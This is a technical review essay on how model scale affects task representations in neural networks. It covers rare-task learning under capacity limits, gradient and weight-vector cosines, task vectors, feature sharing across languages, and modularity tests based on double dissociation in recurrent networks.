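Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose that wider networks learn features that narrower ones don't because tasks compete for limited capacity. In their theory, a network learns several linear regression tasks at once. All the tasks share an encoder, which keeps *N* directions of the input and discards the rest, but each task has its own output weights.

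Each feature has a strength λ, which is how much of the variance in the task's correct answers it accounts for. If the task makes up a fraction π of the training data, the feature's "utility" is

*u* = πλ

Huang and colleagues proved that the best encoder of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has two features, *c₁* with strength 1 and *c₂* with strength 0.2. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, *r*, with strength 1. The utilities are 0.9 for *c₁*, 0.18 for *c₂* and 0.1 for *r*.

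| Width | Features kept | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c₁* | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | *c₁*, *c₂* | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | *c₁*, *c₂*, *r* | 0 | 0 |

At width 2, the encoder could learn the rare task completely, but it uses its second dimension for a minor refinement to the common task because that reduces the average loss more. More data with the same mix of tasks wouldn't help. But if the rare task made up 20% of the data, its utility would be 0.2 and that of *c₂* would be 0.16, so a network of width 2 would learn the rare task. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that showing a model a task more often may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger.

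The critical width for a rare feature is the smallest *N* at which the *N*th most useful common feature is no more useful than the rare feature. In the example, the common features have utilities of 0.9, 0.18 and then zero, so the critical width is 3.

### Why a narrow network loses what it learns

The theory also describes what happens during training. Let δ be the part of the common tasks' signal that the encoder has not captured, weighted by how often each task appears. Huang and colleagues showed that the size of the common tasks' gradient on the encoder is at most

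2√(λ₁δ)

where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common features (not a feature's strength, as λ was above). Once a network has learned the common tasks well, δ is small and they hardly change the encoder.

This limit alone doesn't distinguish wide networks from narrow ones. In the example, the best encoder of width 1 has a δ of 0.18, so the limit is about 0.8. But the actual common gradient there is zero, because the encoder already does as well as it can on the common task. At width 2, δ and the limit are both zero, yet the network still can't keep the rare feature.

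The difference appears when a rare example disturbs the encoder. At width 2, turning the second direction from *c₂* towards *r* by an angle θ changes the average loss by

(0.18 − 0.1) sin²θ

The average loss goes up, so further training undoes the turn. At width 3, a spare direction can turn towards *r* without raising the loss on the common task. This lowers the average loss by 0.1 sin²θ, so the rare feature stays.

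Huang and colleagues also calculated how quickly a single-neuron network forgets a rare task while training on a common one, when each task depends on one direction and the two directions are orthogonal. If the neuron starts near the common direction, each common update multiplies its small tilt towards the rare direction by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, only about 14% of the tilt remains after 100 common updates. Although the task directions are orthogonal, the tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions because both tasks depend on the same neuron.

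In experiments with 32 such regression tasks, width predicted which tasks the networks learned, and training ten times longer did not change the result. The researchers then withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and supplied the missing examples in one batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task but lost it before the next batch, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it.

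The theory assumes that the tasks use orthogonal directions at every width, so it does not show that larger networks make tasks orthogonal. Without this assumption, a rare task could benefit from overlap. If *r* were the same direction as *c₁*, a network of width 1 would learn both tasks, since each has its own output weights.

The activations in this model also overlap completely at every width. Inputs for all the tasks come from the same distribution, and the encoder processes them the same way, so the hidden vectors for the common and rare tasks have the same distribution too. With enough inputs, their trace overlap would be 1 at both width 1 and width 3. Greater width reduces interference between the tasks without making their activations more orthogonal.

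### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on five OLMo language models, which they call 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. The hidden width rises from 64 to 4,096. Unlike in most studies of model size, all the models have the same depth (16 layers) except the smallest, which has 8. They trained the models on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks.

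Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two tokens and predicted a label for whether the first had the smaller value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" means "true". In the modular addition task, the model predicted the token for the sum of the two values, wrapping around at 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs were for training and the rest for testing, so a model that only memorised the training pairs would fail the test.

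The researchers varied how many task examples they inserted, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks better than smaller ones did, on both training and test pairs. For modular addition, only the larger models generalised to new pairs, and only when examples were frequent. Models learned less well when the comparison examples came in clumps up to 100 batches apart, even though the overall frequency was the same. This supports the idea that models lose part of a rare task between examples.

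Huang and colleagues also compared the models at equal loss on ordinary text, because a larger model might be better at everything. The loss on the comparison task followed nearly the same curve at every size when the task appeared at least about ten times per batch. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving. This is good evidence that size matters more for rare tasks, though it comes from a single task. All the models used the same learning rate schedule, which may not have suited every width equally.

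The larger models also contained more of the features that the tasks require. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer that represented the order of the tokens. When they replaced its value with that from another example, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time. This direction was easier to recover from the activations of larger models. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns in the activations and summed the counts over all layers, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage because it has half as many layers. In both cases, they measured whether a feature was present, not whether it was orthogonal to the features for ordinary text.

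### What the gradient cosines measure

The most direct evidence on interference comes from gradients in the 20M, 300M and 1B models. Huang and colleagues computed a reference gradient for the comparison task using all 10,000 pairs. During training, they compared it with the gradient from ordinary text, using only the neurons with the largest gradients in the first MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). The cosine between the two gradients was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.0000758 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. They describe the two gradients as almost orthogonal in the larger models.

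But the gradients probably have more entries in the larger model. Each neuron in that layer has one incoming weight for every dimension of the hidden layer, which has 192 dimensions in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. The paper doesn't give the number of neurons used, but if it was the same in both models, the 1B gradient has nearly 11 times as many entries, and the cosine between two unrelated gradients would vary about 3.3 times less. The reported variation fell from 0.09 to 0.02, a factor of about 4.5, so the larger number of entries could explain most of the drop.

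Chance would not explain the average of 0.10 in the 20M model, because unrelated vectors have an average cosine of zero. The "random collisions" to which Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity should produce both positive and negative cosines, which would largely cancel out. The positive sign also counts against an explanation based on harmful interference, because it means that a small training step on ordinary text would, on average, slightly reduce the loss on the comparison task. A more useful comparison would report how often the cosine was negative and include a baseline from unrelated gradients with the same number of entries.

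The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the gradients, and the theory predicts that the gradients of common tasks become small in wider models. A large gradient and a tiny one in the same direction have the same cosine with the task gradient, but the large one does much more damage. The results on withheld and clumped examples are better evidence for the theory because they show the loss of learning that it predicts.

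A gradient cosine near zero also does not mean that the activations are orthogonal, because the gradients depend on the error signals passed back from the layers above as well as on the activations. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the activations for the inserted tasks overlapped with those for ordinary text, so their experiments do not show whether the larger models represented the tasks more orthogonally.

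## What language models separate and what they share across tasks

To test directly whether the vision result carries over to tasks, a study would give the same tasks to language models of several sizes and measure how much the task representations overlap at comparable layers. None of the studies below does all of this. Some measure how task representations are arranged in one model or a few unrelated ones, and others compare model sizes but measure something other than this overlap.

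### Number tasks

Hu and colleagues come closest to measuring overlap between tasks. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics. These models differ in architecture, objective and training data as well as size, so the study does not test the effect of scale.

Their overlap scores come from the mathematics model, and they worked mainly with a layer about three quarters of the way through each network. For each number task, they took enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance, then computed the fraction of another task's variance that lay along those components. This fraction was below 0.2 for most pairs of tasks. The exceptions were closely related pairs, such as naming the next number and naming the previous one, which scored 0.36 to 0.42.

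Hu and colleagues conclude from these seemingly low scores that the model keeps its tasks apart to reduce interference, but they give no chance level for comparison. Chance overlap is again *k*/*P* for *k* random directions, where *P* is the model's width, 3,584. Nine numbers in five sentences make 45 vectors per task, so *k* is at most 44 and chance overlap is at most about 0.012. A pair of tasks that scores 0.2 shares about sixteen times as much as two unrelated sets of vectors would, and that overlap needs explaining.

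There is better evidence that the tasks share an arrangement of the numbers. Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled one task's representations to fit another's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.010, but rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when they shuffled which number was which. So the numbers 1 to 9 keep much the same relations to one another from task to task, even where the tasks' representations lie in mostly different directions.

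They also report correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between tasks, using SVCCA, which reduces each set of representations to its top components and then finds combinations of components in the two sets that rise and fall together. With so few inputs, some of this correlation would appear even in unrelated data. If each task kept 20 components from 45 vectors, unrelated data would have an average squared correlation of 20/44, and an average correlation of about 0.6. The shuffled comparison doesn't have this problem.

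Within a task, the model also represented different properties of a number along different directions. The direction that separated odd from even numbers was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for size, while the one that separated primes from composites was at 68.8 degrees. Part of this difference arises because, between 1 and 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. A line from the average prime to the average composite will therefore tilt towards larger numbers, even if the model represents primality and size independently.

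### Text domains and model capacity

Zhao (2025) did vary model size in an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization*. Zhao trained BERT models from scratch on Amazon reviews from five product categories, such as books and electronics. The largest model had 110 million parameters, and the others had narrower hidden layers that reduced their capacity to as little as 10% of that. Every model was trained to fill in missing words, so the categories are domains of text rather than tasks.

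Zhao also trained a separate specialist model on each category and used SVCCA to compare each specialist's layers with the generalist's. The thesis concludes that larger generalists store more domain-specific information, especially about words typical of one domain. Its lay summary describes this as larger models separating domains better.

However, the comparison is between a generalist and a specialist, both given book reviews, rather than between book reviews and electronics reviews inside the generalist. If the generalist and all the specialists learned the same general-purpose representation, every comparison would give a high score even though the domains overlapped completely.

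A second difficulty is that the generalist and the specialist for books started from identical weights, so their similarity was 1 before training and fell from there, most of all in the layers near the output. Training can change the representations of wider networks less, so two wide networks might remain similar because neither had moved far from the shared starting point. If the effect is stronger for domain-specific words, that counts somewhat against this explanation, though rarer words also receive fewer updates. The range of sizes was also narrower in practice than it looks, because with the standard amount of data, the loss fell from 4.79 at 10% capacity to 2.45 at 50%, but only to 2.44 at full capacity.

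In a later chapter, Zhao compares how one large language model represents more than 60 tasks before and after training on instructions. Early layers were mostly general-purpose, middle layers took on task-specific information quickly, and later layers refined it. How much the tasks' representations differ probably depends a good deal on the layer, so it is risky to compare one layer in a small model with one layer in a large one.

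### Task vectors taken from prompts

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. After "hot: cold" and "tall: short", for example, a model will usually complete "wet:" with "dry". Researchers have found that a single activation vector, which they call a task vector, can carry much of what the model has inferred about the task.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted such vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer in a prompt with several examples, then used them to replace the activations at the same position in a prompt with no examples. If the model then did the task, the vector had carried the information about the task. This worked for 12 of 14 simple tasks, such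 as finding antonyms or translating words. For the other two, which involved counting colours or fruit in a list, the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave.

They also trained linear classifiers to identify the task from the activations at various tokens. The classifiers succeeded at nearly every point in the prompt, but inserting the vectors from most of those points into a new prompt did not make the model perform the task. This matters for the function claim because representations can differ by task without controlling the model's behaviour.

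All three sizes showed this pattern, as did Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. But Li and colleagues compared how well vectors transferred, not how orthogonal they were. Successful classification doesn't imply orthogonality either, because a linear classifier can separate two clusters only a few degrees apart if each is tight enough. Li and colleagues also found that a model represents a task on its own differently from the same task as one step in a longer exercise, so a task may not have one fixed subspace in which to measure overlap.

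In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks have similar representations. They used 1,600 puzzles in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A puzzle might require recolouring the shapes inside a box or moving a shape to the edge. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the examples, averaged them over eight sets of examples for each puzzle, and subtracted the average over all puzzles.

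They then picked a puzzle, a second that used the same operation and a third that used a different one, and checked whether the first was closer to the second than to the third. In Qwen3.5-27B, it was closer in 73.4% of comparisons at the best layer, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they grouped puzzles by broader concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The result for operations fell only to 71.6% when they compared puzzles with similar-looking grids, so visual resemblance explains little of it.

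The tasks in this study have partly shared representations, which are more similar when the tasks require similar things of the model. Size seems to matter less than one might expect, since Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern to Qwen3.5-27B, although it solved 33% of the test grids and the larger model solved 63%. An 18-million-parameter network trained from scratch on the puzzles scored 86.2% for operations, but that score is for task vectors learned directly during training, which aren't comparable with a language model's activations. Mondorf and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the models use this similarity structure to solve the puzzles.

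### Task vectors in weights

"Task vector" can also mean the changes to a model's weights from fine-tuning it on a task. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model on different tasks and subtracted the pretrained weights from each copy to get these vectors. Adding several of them to the original model's weights gave a single model that could do several of the tasks. The vectors for different image classification tasks were mostly close to orthogonal, and Ilharco and colleagues suggested that this is why adding them causes little interference. The most similar vectors came from related tasks, such as those that involve reading digits.

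Orthogonal changes can alter the same weights, so this finding doesn't establish the storage claim. If one task changes two weights by (1, 1) and another changes them by (1, −1), the changes are orthogonal, but both tasks have altered both weights.

A small cosine between weight changes is not evidence that training has kept the tasks apart, because near-orthogonality is also expected by chance. Two unrelated vectors with *N* entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√*N*. For 100 million weights that is 0.0001, so even a cosine of 0.05 would be 500 times the typical chance value. The true chance level is probably higher, because fine-tuning tends to concentrate its changes in relatively few directions.

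In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) compared model sizes by merging up to eight fine-tuned versions of PaLM 2 models with 1 to 64 billion parameters. The larger models merged more successfully. The typical chance cosine falls by a factor of eight over that range, which could make merging easier without any learned separation. Merging also worked better when the starting model was already good at following instructions. A better starting model may need smaller changes for each task, and small changes interfere less regardless of the angle between them.

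Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a seemingly contrary claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analysed more than 1,100 models, including 500 adapters (small sets of added weights, each trained for one task) for Mistral-7B. They found that within a given architecture, a few directions per layer capture most of the variation between models trained on different tasks.

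A shared subspace can hold orthogonal task vectors, but not many. At most 16 vectors can be mutually orthogonal in 16 dimensions. If 500 of them lay there, the average squared cosine between them would be at least

(500 − 16) / (16 × 499) ≈ 0.06

which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.25. Hundreds of tasks can't all be much closer to orthogonal than this unless a good part of their weight changes lies outside the shared directions. That is possible, because the shared directions capture most of the variation and not all of it. The study describes what models of the same architecture have in common, so it doesn't show whether larger models share more or less.

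### Features shared across languages

The clearest sign that sharing increases with size comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and broke down its activations into features. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either.

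In the middle layers, translations of the same paragraph shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did. Near the input and output, the features were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller, 18-layer model, and the gap was especially large for languages with different scripts. The proportion was more than twice as large, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

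More sharing of this kind makes representations less orthogonal. Suppose that two translations each activate the same number of features, all equally strong and mutually orthogonal. If the shared proportion is *J*, the cosine between the two representations is 2*J*/(1 + *J*). Doubling *J* from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the cosine from 0.33 to 0.57. In this respect, the change with model size is the opposite of the change in the vision models.

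The comparison covers only two models. Each needed its own set of features, so some of the difference could reflect how well those features describe each model. The two translations also have the same meaning, so they are more like two versions of one input than two tasks. A larger model could represent translations more similarly while making its representations of unrelated tasks more distinct.

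### When tasks share underlying factors

In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) show how separation and sharing can arise from the same training. Their networks receive noisy measurements of a hidden point whose coordinates are the underlying factors, which might be the amounts of food and water on offer. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a weighted combination of the factors, and the network answers all the questions at once.

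They proved that if the questions cover every factor and the measurements are noisy, a network that answers optimally must contain an estimate of the hidden point. Because of the noise, the network has to compute the probability of each answer, which depends on how far the point lies from the boundary between yes and no. If the network's state encodes enough of these distances, it determines the point's position. They also proved that for randomly chosen questions, the directions for the factors become orthogonal as the number of tasks grows well beyond the number of factors.

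A small example shows why. Suppose there are four tasks with these weights:

| Task | Weight on food | Weight on water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Adding a unit of food changes the scores on the four tasks by (1, 0.8, 0, 0.6), and adding a unit of water changes them by (0, 0.6, 1, −0.8). These are the directions for food and water in the space of task scores. With only the first two tasks, the directions would be (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.6), which are about 51 degrees apart. With all four, their inner product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so they are orthogonal. With random tasks, the products don't cancel exactly, but their average approaches zero as more tasks are added.

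The tasks themselves have not separated. The weights for tasks 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.8, however many other tasks there are. The tasks also could not all be orthogonal, because they combine only two factors. With 24 tasks, the average squared cosine between different tasks is at least 22/46, or about 0.48. The network also computes every answer from the same activations, so the measured overlap between the activations for two tasks would be 1.

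In the experiments, the angles between factors in recurrent networks approached 90 degrees when the tasks greatly outnumbered the factors. In GPT-2-style transformers, this happened once there were about as many tasks as factors. A readout trained on three quarters of the space also predicted the factors in the remaining quarter, with a median *r*² of 0.96 in recurrent networks with two factors. Individual units in both kinds of network responded to both factors, so the factors shared neurons even though they had separate directions.

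The number of tasks drives this result, and Vafidis and colleagues did not study the effect of model size. Scale could still matter indirectly. Huang and colleagues found that larger language models learn more of the rare tasks in their training data, and learning more tasks may make a model more likely to represent their common factors in separate directions. It is uncertain whether this happens in practice, because Vafidis and colleagues argue that the result requires a network to perform all the tasks at once, and a language model usually performs one task per prompt.

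### Geometry organised for prediction

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports a marked difference between small and large language models. The finding is about the unembedding, not task overlap, though the two are easy to confuse. The unembedding is the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for every possible next token, and it responds more strongly to some directions than to others. Xu tested whether distances between representations at a given layer matched distances along the directions used to read out predictions better than they matched distances in random subspaces of the same size.

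Seven of the models were from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three were from other families. In all ten, some intermediate layers were strongly aligned with the output, at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random subspaces. This alignment lasted throughout training in Pythia models with a width of 2,048 or more, but in those with a width of 1,024 or less it faded in the late layers, even as the models got better at prediction.

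Xu attributes the fading to a few dominant directions that drift away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the small models still had the predictive structure. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest that these directions could also distort a cosine or a trace overlap. The distortion could be greater in small models than in large ones.

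But alignment with the output doesn't measure overlap between tasks. Suppose the unembedding responds strongly to two directions. A model could use one for arithmetic and the other for grammar, or use the same one for both. The representations would lie entirely within the readout directions either way, but the overlap between the tasks would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Xu didn't divide the inputs into tasks, so the result can't distinguish these cases.

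The scale claim is also less secure than its presentation at a major conference might suggest. Xu has since rewritten the preprint as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) and dropped the claim from the main text. The new version also puts less emphasis on distance. Xu changed the final activation vector along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. This moved the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predictions several times as much. These directions carry much of the difference between the most likely tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the".

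Two tasks could therefore have nearly parallel representations at the last layer and still lead to different answers. Xu tested only the final activation vector, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether small differences matter as much in earlier layers.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimated the effective number of dimensions in the part of the representation closest to the prediction, and found that it stayed about the same across eighteen models of different widths, at five depths. If the representations for each task also kept a fixed number of dimensions, random placement alone would make them overlap less in a wider model.

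### A possible pattern

These findings are compatible if larger models share more of what tasks have in common and also separate more of what differs. Translations of a paragraph have the same meaning, and the larger Claude model represented them with more of the same features. The number tasks share relations between numbers but need different answers, and one model kept the relations while using mostly different directions for each task. On this view, task overlap could rise with scale for tasks that rely on the same factors and fall for tasks that don't.

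*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained next-token predictors of several widths and depths, and repeatedly compared the similarities between their representations with two idealised patterns, one based on similarity of meaning and the other only on the labels the model had to predict. Early in training, the representations resembled the meaning-based pattern. Later they moved towards the label-based one, though not all the way. Both effects were stronger in wider models, while depth mattered less. A wider model could therefore show more sharing than a narrow one at one point in training and more separation at another.

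The pattern remains a conjecture for large language models, because studies that measure relations between tasks don't vary model size in a controlled way, and controlled comparisons of size don't measure overlap between tasks. Testing it would require models from one family, trained on the same data, and tasks chosen in advance so that some pairs share factors and others don't. If the conjecture is right, larger models should show more overlap between tasks that share factors and less between tasks that don't, after correcting for chance. An equal fall in overlap for both kinds of pair would favour the simpler view that scale makes all tasks more orthogonal.

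## Whether orthogonal representations imply separate modules

Suppose a well-controlled study did find that task representations become more orthogonal as language models grow. It would be tempting to conclude that large models have separate modules for separate abilities, somewhat as a body has separate organs. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. At some layer, the representations of two tasks hardly overlap.
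2. Each task therefore has a subspace of its own at that layer.
3. Different machinery uses each subspace, so damage to one piece of machinery would harm only one task.
4. The weights of that machinery store the ability.

The vision study provides little evidence that task representations are orthogonal, since it compared classes and even its pretrained ResNet101 had an average overlap of 0.466. But future studies may find much lower overlap between tasks, so this section considers whether that would imply separate modules.

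### From low overlap to separate subspaces

If the overlap is exactly zero, every vector from one task is orthogonal to every vector from the other, so the two tasks occupy orthogonal subspaces. Removing everything in task A's subspace would erase task A's activity at that layer and leave task B's unchanged.

In practice the overlap is small but not zero, and two tasks with a small overlap can still depend on the same direction. Suppose a layer has three units. During task A, its activations are (10, 0, 1) when the right answer is "yes" and (10, 0, −1) when it is "no". During task B, they are (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). The first two units only indicate which task the network is doing, and the third unit encodes the answer in both tasks. If the two answers are equally common, the second-moment matrices have diagonals of (100, 0, 1) and (0, 100, 1), with zeros elsewhere. The trace overlap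 is then 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, yet removing the third unit reduces both tasks to chance.

Networks often represent which task they are doing. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. Four of the tasks had largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, a sequential task that required working memory, had a nearly orthogonal one. But the analysis covered the period when a cue indicated which task to do, so the low overlap may reflect how the networks represented the instruction as much as how they made the choice.

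### Orthogonal representations on shared neurons

In a layer with two neurons, task A might produce (1, 0) and task B (0, 1), so that each task has its own neuron. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) for task A and (−0.71, 0.71) for task B. Their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still orthogonal, but both neurons are now active in both tasks.

The next layer can recover task A's signal as 0.71*h₁* + 0.71*h₂* and task B's as −0.71*h₁* + 0.71*h₂*. Setting the first neuron to zero cuts both signals from 1 to 0.5. It also creates crosstalk, with task A's signal rising from 0 to 0.5 while the network is doing task B. Removing the direction (0.71, 0.71) erases task A's signal and leaves task B's intact.

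The unrotated layer has unit-level modularity, meaning different functions depend on different neurons. The rotated layer has only subspace modularity, where different functions depend on different subspaces that may share neurons. Trace overlap can't distinguish the two layers, because rotation doesn't change inner products and the overlap is zero for both. This kind of neuron sharing doesn't require superposition, since the layer has as many dimensions as tasks.

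### One neuron that serves both tasks

Even when each task has its own neuron at one layer, the next layer may treat them alike. Suppose that task A produces (*x*, 0) and task B produces (0, *y*), and that a single later neuron computes

relu(*x* + *y*)

When the signals are positive, this neuron passes on *x* during task A and *y* during task B. The representations at the first layer are orthogonal, but removing the later neuron stops the network from doing either task. A network might work like this if two tasks require the same operation on different inputs, such as comparing two prices and comparing two dates.

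Ablating one part of the first layer would harm only task A, and ablating another part would harm only task B, which is a perfect double dissociation. Someone who tested only that layer might conclude that the network has two modules, even though both tasks share all the later layers. Similarly, if a network received addition problems in the left half of an image and subtraction problems in the right half, its input pixels would show a double dissociation before the network had computed anything.

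### When activations can't be negative

If no activation can be negative, as in the six-weight network, zero overlap implies separate neurons, because no negative term can cancel a positive one in the inner product. Setting task A's neurons to zero then leaves task B's activity unchanged, because those neurons were already at zero during task B. The rotated example has zero overlap without separate neurons only because it has a negative activation.

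The argument requires the overlap to be exactly zero. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (1, 10) have a trace overlap of only 0.04, but both neurons are active in each vector.

The non-negativity condition may not hold for the ResNets in the vision study. Penultimate features can't be negative in a standard ResNet, but Ramasesh and colleagues report using group normalisation and weight standardisation instead of batch normalisation, and they don't state whether the features can be negative in these networks. Even if they can't, an overlap of 0.466 is much too high for the argument to work. For tight clusters, it corresponds to a cosine of about 0.68. The vectors (5, 2) and (2, 5) have a cosine of 0.69, even though both neurons are active for both vectors. The argument doesn't apply at all to the vision transformers, because their activations can be negative.

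### Specialised neurons and shared dynamics

Research on recurrent networks, which repeatedly update their own activity, has examined whether orthogonal activity goes with separate neurons. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The units formed clusters, and switching off a cluster harmed the tasks that needed a particular computation but spared others. These clusters appeared in networks with non-negative activations, but the same method revealed none in networks that use the function tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

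In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) argued that the tanh networks have similar clusters, but not along the axes of individual units. In their account, a network performs well only if it keeps computations that could interfere with each other in orthogonal subspaces. If activations can't be negative and training penalises high activity, the easiest way to do this is to use different units for different computations. With tanh, the subspaces can lie at any angle to the units, as in the rotated example.

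They also found that a module in these networks usually corresponds to part of a task rather than a whole task. For example, one task required the network to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, while another required it to respond in the opposite direction. Both relied on the same ring attractor, a ring of stable activity states in which each position stands for a remembered direction. Driscoll and colleagues call this kind of reusable activity pattern a dynamical motif. Switching off the units that move a remembered direction into the output affected only tasks with a delayed response, and it disrupted the response in both of these tasks.

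Overlap in activity was often a good sign that tasks shared a mechanism. Two categorisation tasks had closely aligned activity and used the same decision boundary, while two tasks without a common computation had little overlap and seemed to depend on different stable states. But low overlap between two periods of activity could also come from a single mechanism that changes direction. The ring attractor lay in directions orthogonal to the output weights during the memory period, then rotated into directions that drove the output during the response period.

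Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether the networks shared motifs only because they were small. They trained networks nearly ten times larger, without the usual noise, and these still shared motifs. This is evidence against the idea that extra capacity alone leads a network to develop separate mechanisms for each task, though even these networks were tiny compared with language models.

### Separation by neurons, by rotation and by a linear map

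Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this dispute into a test with three levels. They look for a matrix Q that converts a layer's activations **h** into new coordinates,

**z** = Q**h**

and divide these into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. The levels differ in what Q may do:

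- At the level of neurons, Q can only reorder the units, so each block is a group of neurons.
- At the level of rotation, Q can also rotate the space, so the blocks are orthogonal subspaces.
- At the level of a general linear map, Q can be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so the subspaces no longer have to be orthogonal.

Each level includes the ones before it. Saha and colleagues ablate a function by converting the activations to **z**, setting that function's block to zero and converting back.

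The general linear map can separate functions whose representations overlap heavily. Suppose that task A produces multiples of **a** = (1, 0) and task B produces multiples of **b** = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. Removing everything along **a** erases task A, but it also shortens **b** to (0, 0.6). Now use the coordinates

*z*_A = *h₁* − (4/3)*h₂*

*z*_B = (5/3)*h₂*

The activations are the sum *z*_A**a** + *z*_B**b**. Setting *z*_A to zero therefore erases any multiple of **a** and leaves any multiple of **b** unchanged. Setting *z*_B to zero does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation between tasks with a trace overlap of 0.64, so separate function does not require orthogonality.

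The limit on stretching matters because directions that are closer together need more uneven stretching to become orthogonal. The condition number of a map is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least. It is 1 for a rotation and 3 for the map above. If the cosine between the task directions were 0.98, a map would need a condition number of about 10 to make them orthogonal.

### The double dissociation index

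Saha and colleagues score each separation with the double dissociation index (DDI),

DDI = max( min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B), 0 )

Here Δ_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task A's block, and δ_A is the drop on task A after removing task B's block. The drops for task B are defined the same way. The index is the smaller intended effect (Δ) minus the larger side effect (δ), with negative results set to zero. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the ablations did very little or that removing either block damaged both tasks.

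They trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 11 of the tasks from the earlier work. Some networks used tanh, and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive. They mainly compared "Anti", which requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, with "DM1", which requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. These two tasks share no computation.

| How Q separates the tasks | DDI in softplus network | DDI in tanh network |
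|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

To calculate the neuron-level scores, Saha and colleagues grouped units by the task during which their activity varied more. By this measure, 74% of units in the softplus network were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Searching for a better grouping raised the tanh network's neuron-level score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore lacks unit-level modularity for these tasks but has substantial subspace modularity, as Driscoll and colleagues had proposed.

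The scores are higher than they look. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responds in random directions is right a fifth of the time. Intact accuracy is above 95%, which puts the practical ceiling for the index at about 0.8. The softplus scores come close to that, and 0.47 is more than half of it. (The general linear map should do at least as well as a rotation, so the slightly lower softplus score shows that training didn't always find the best map.)

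The separation disappeared for tasks that share a computation. When Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, the best DDI from any linear map was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. When they paired it with a version that also requires ignoring irrelevant stimuli, the figures were 0.05 and 0.002. So even within one network, whether two tasks have separate subspaces depends on what the tasks require.

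The networks receive a separate input identifying each task. Removing a task's block might remove only this instruction and leave the computation for the task intact. The related pairs also had separate instructions but hardly dissociated, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a network that can no longer distinguish two similar tasks may still give the right answer.

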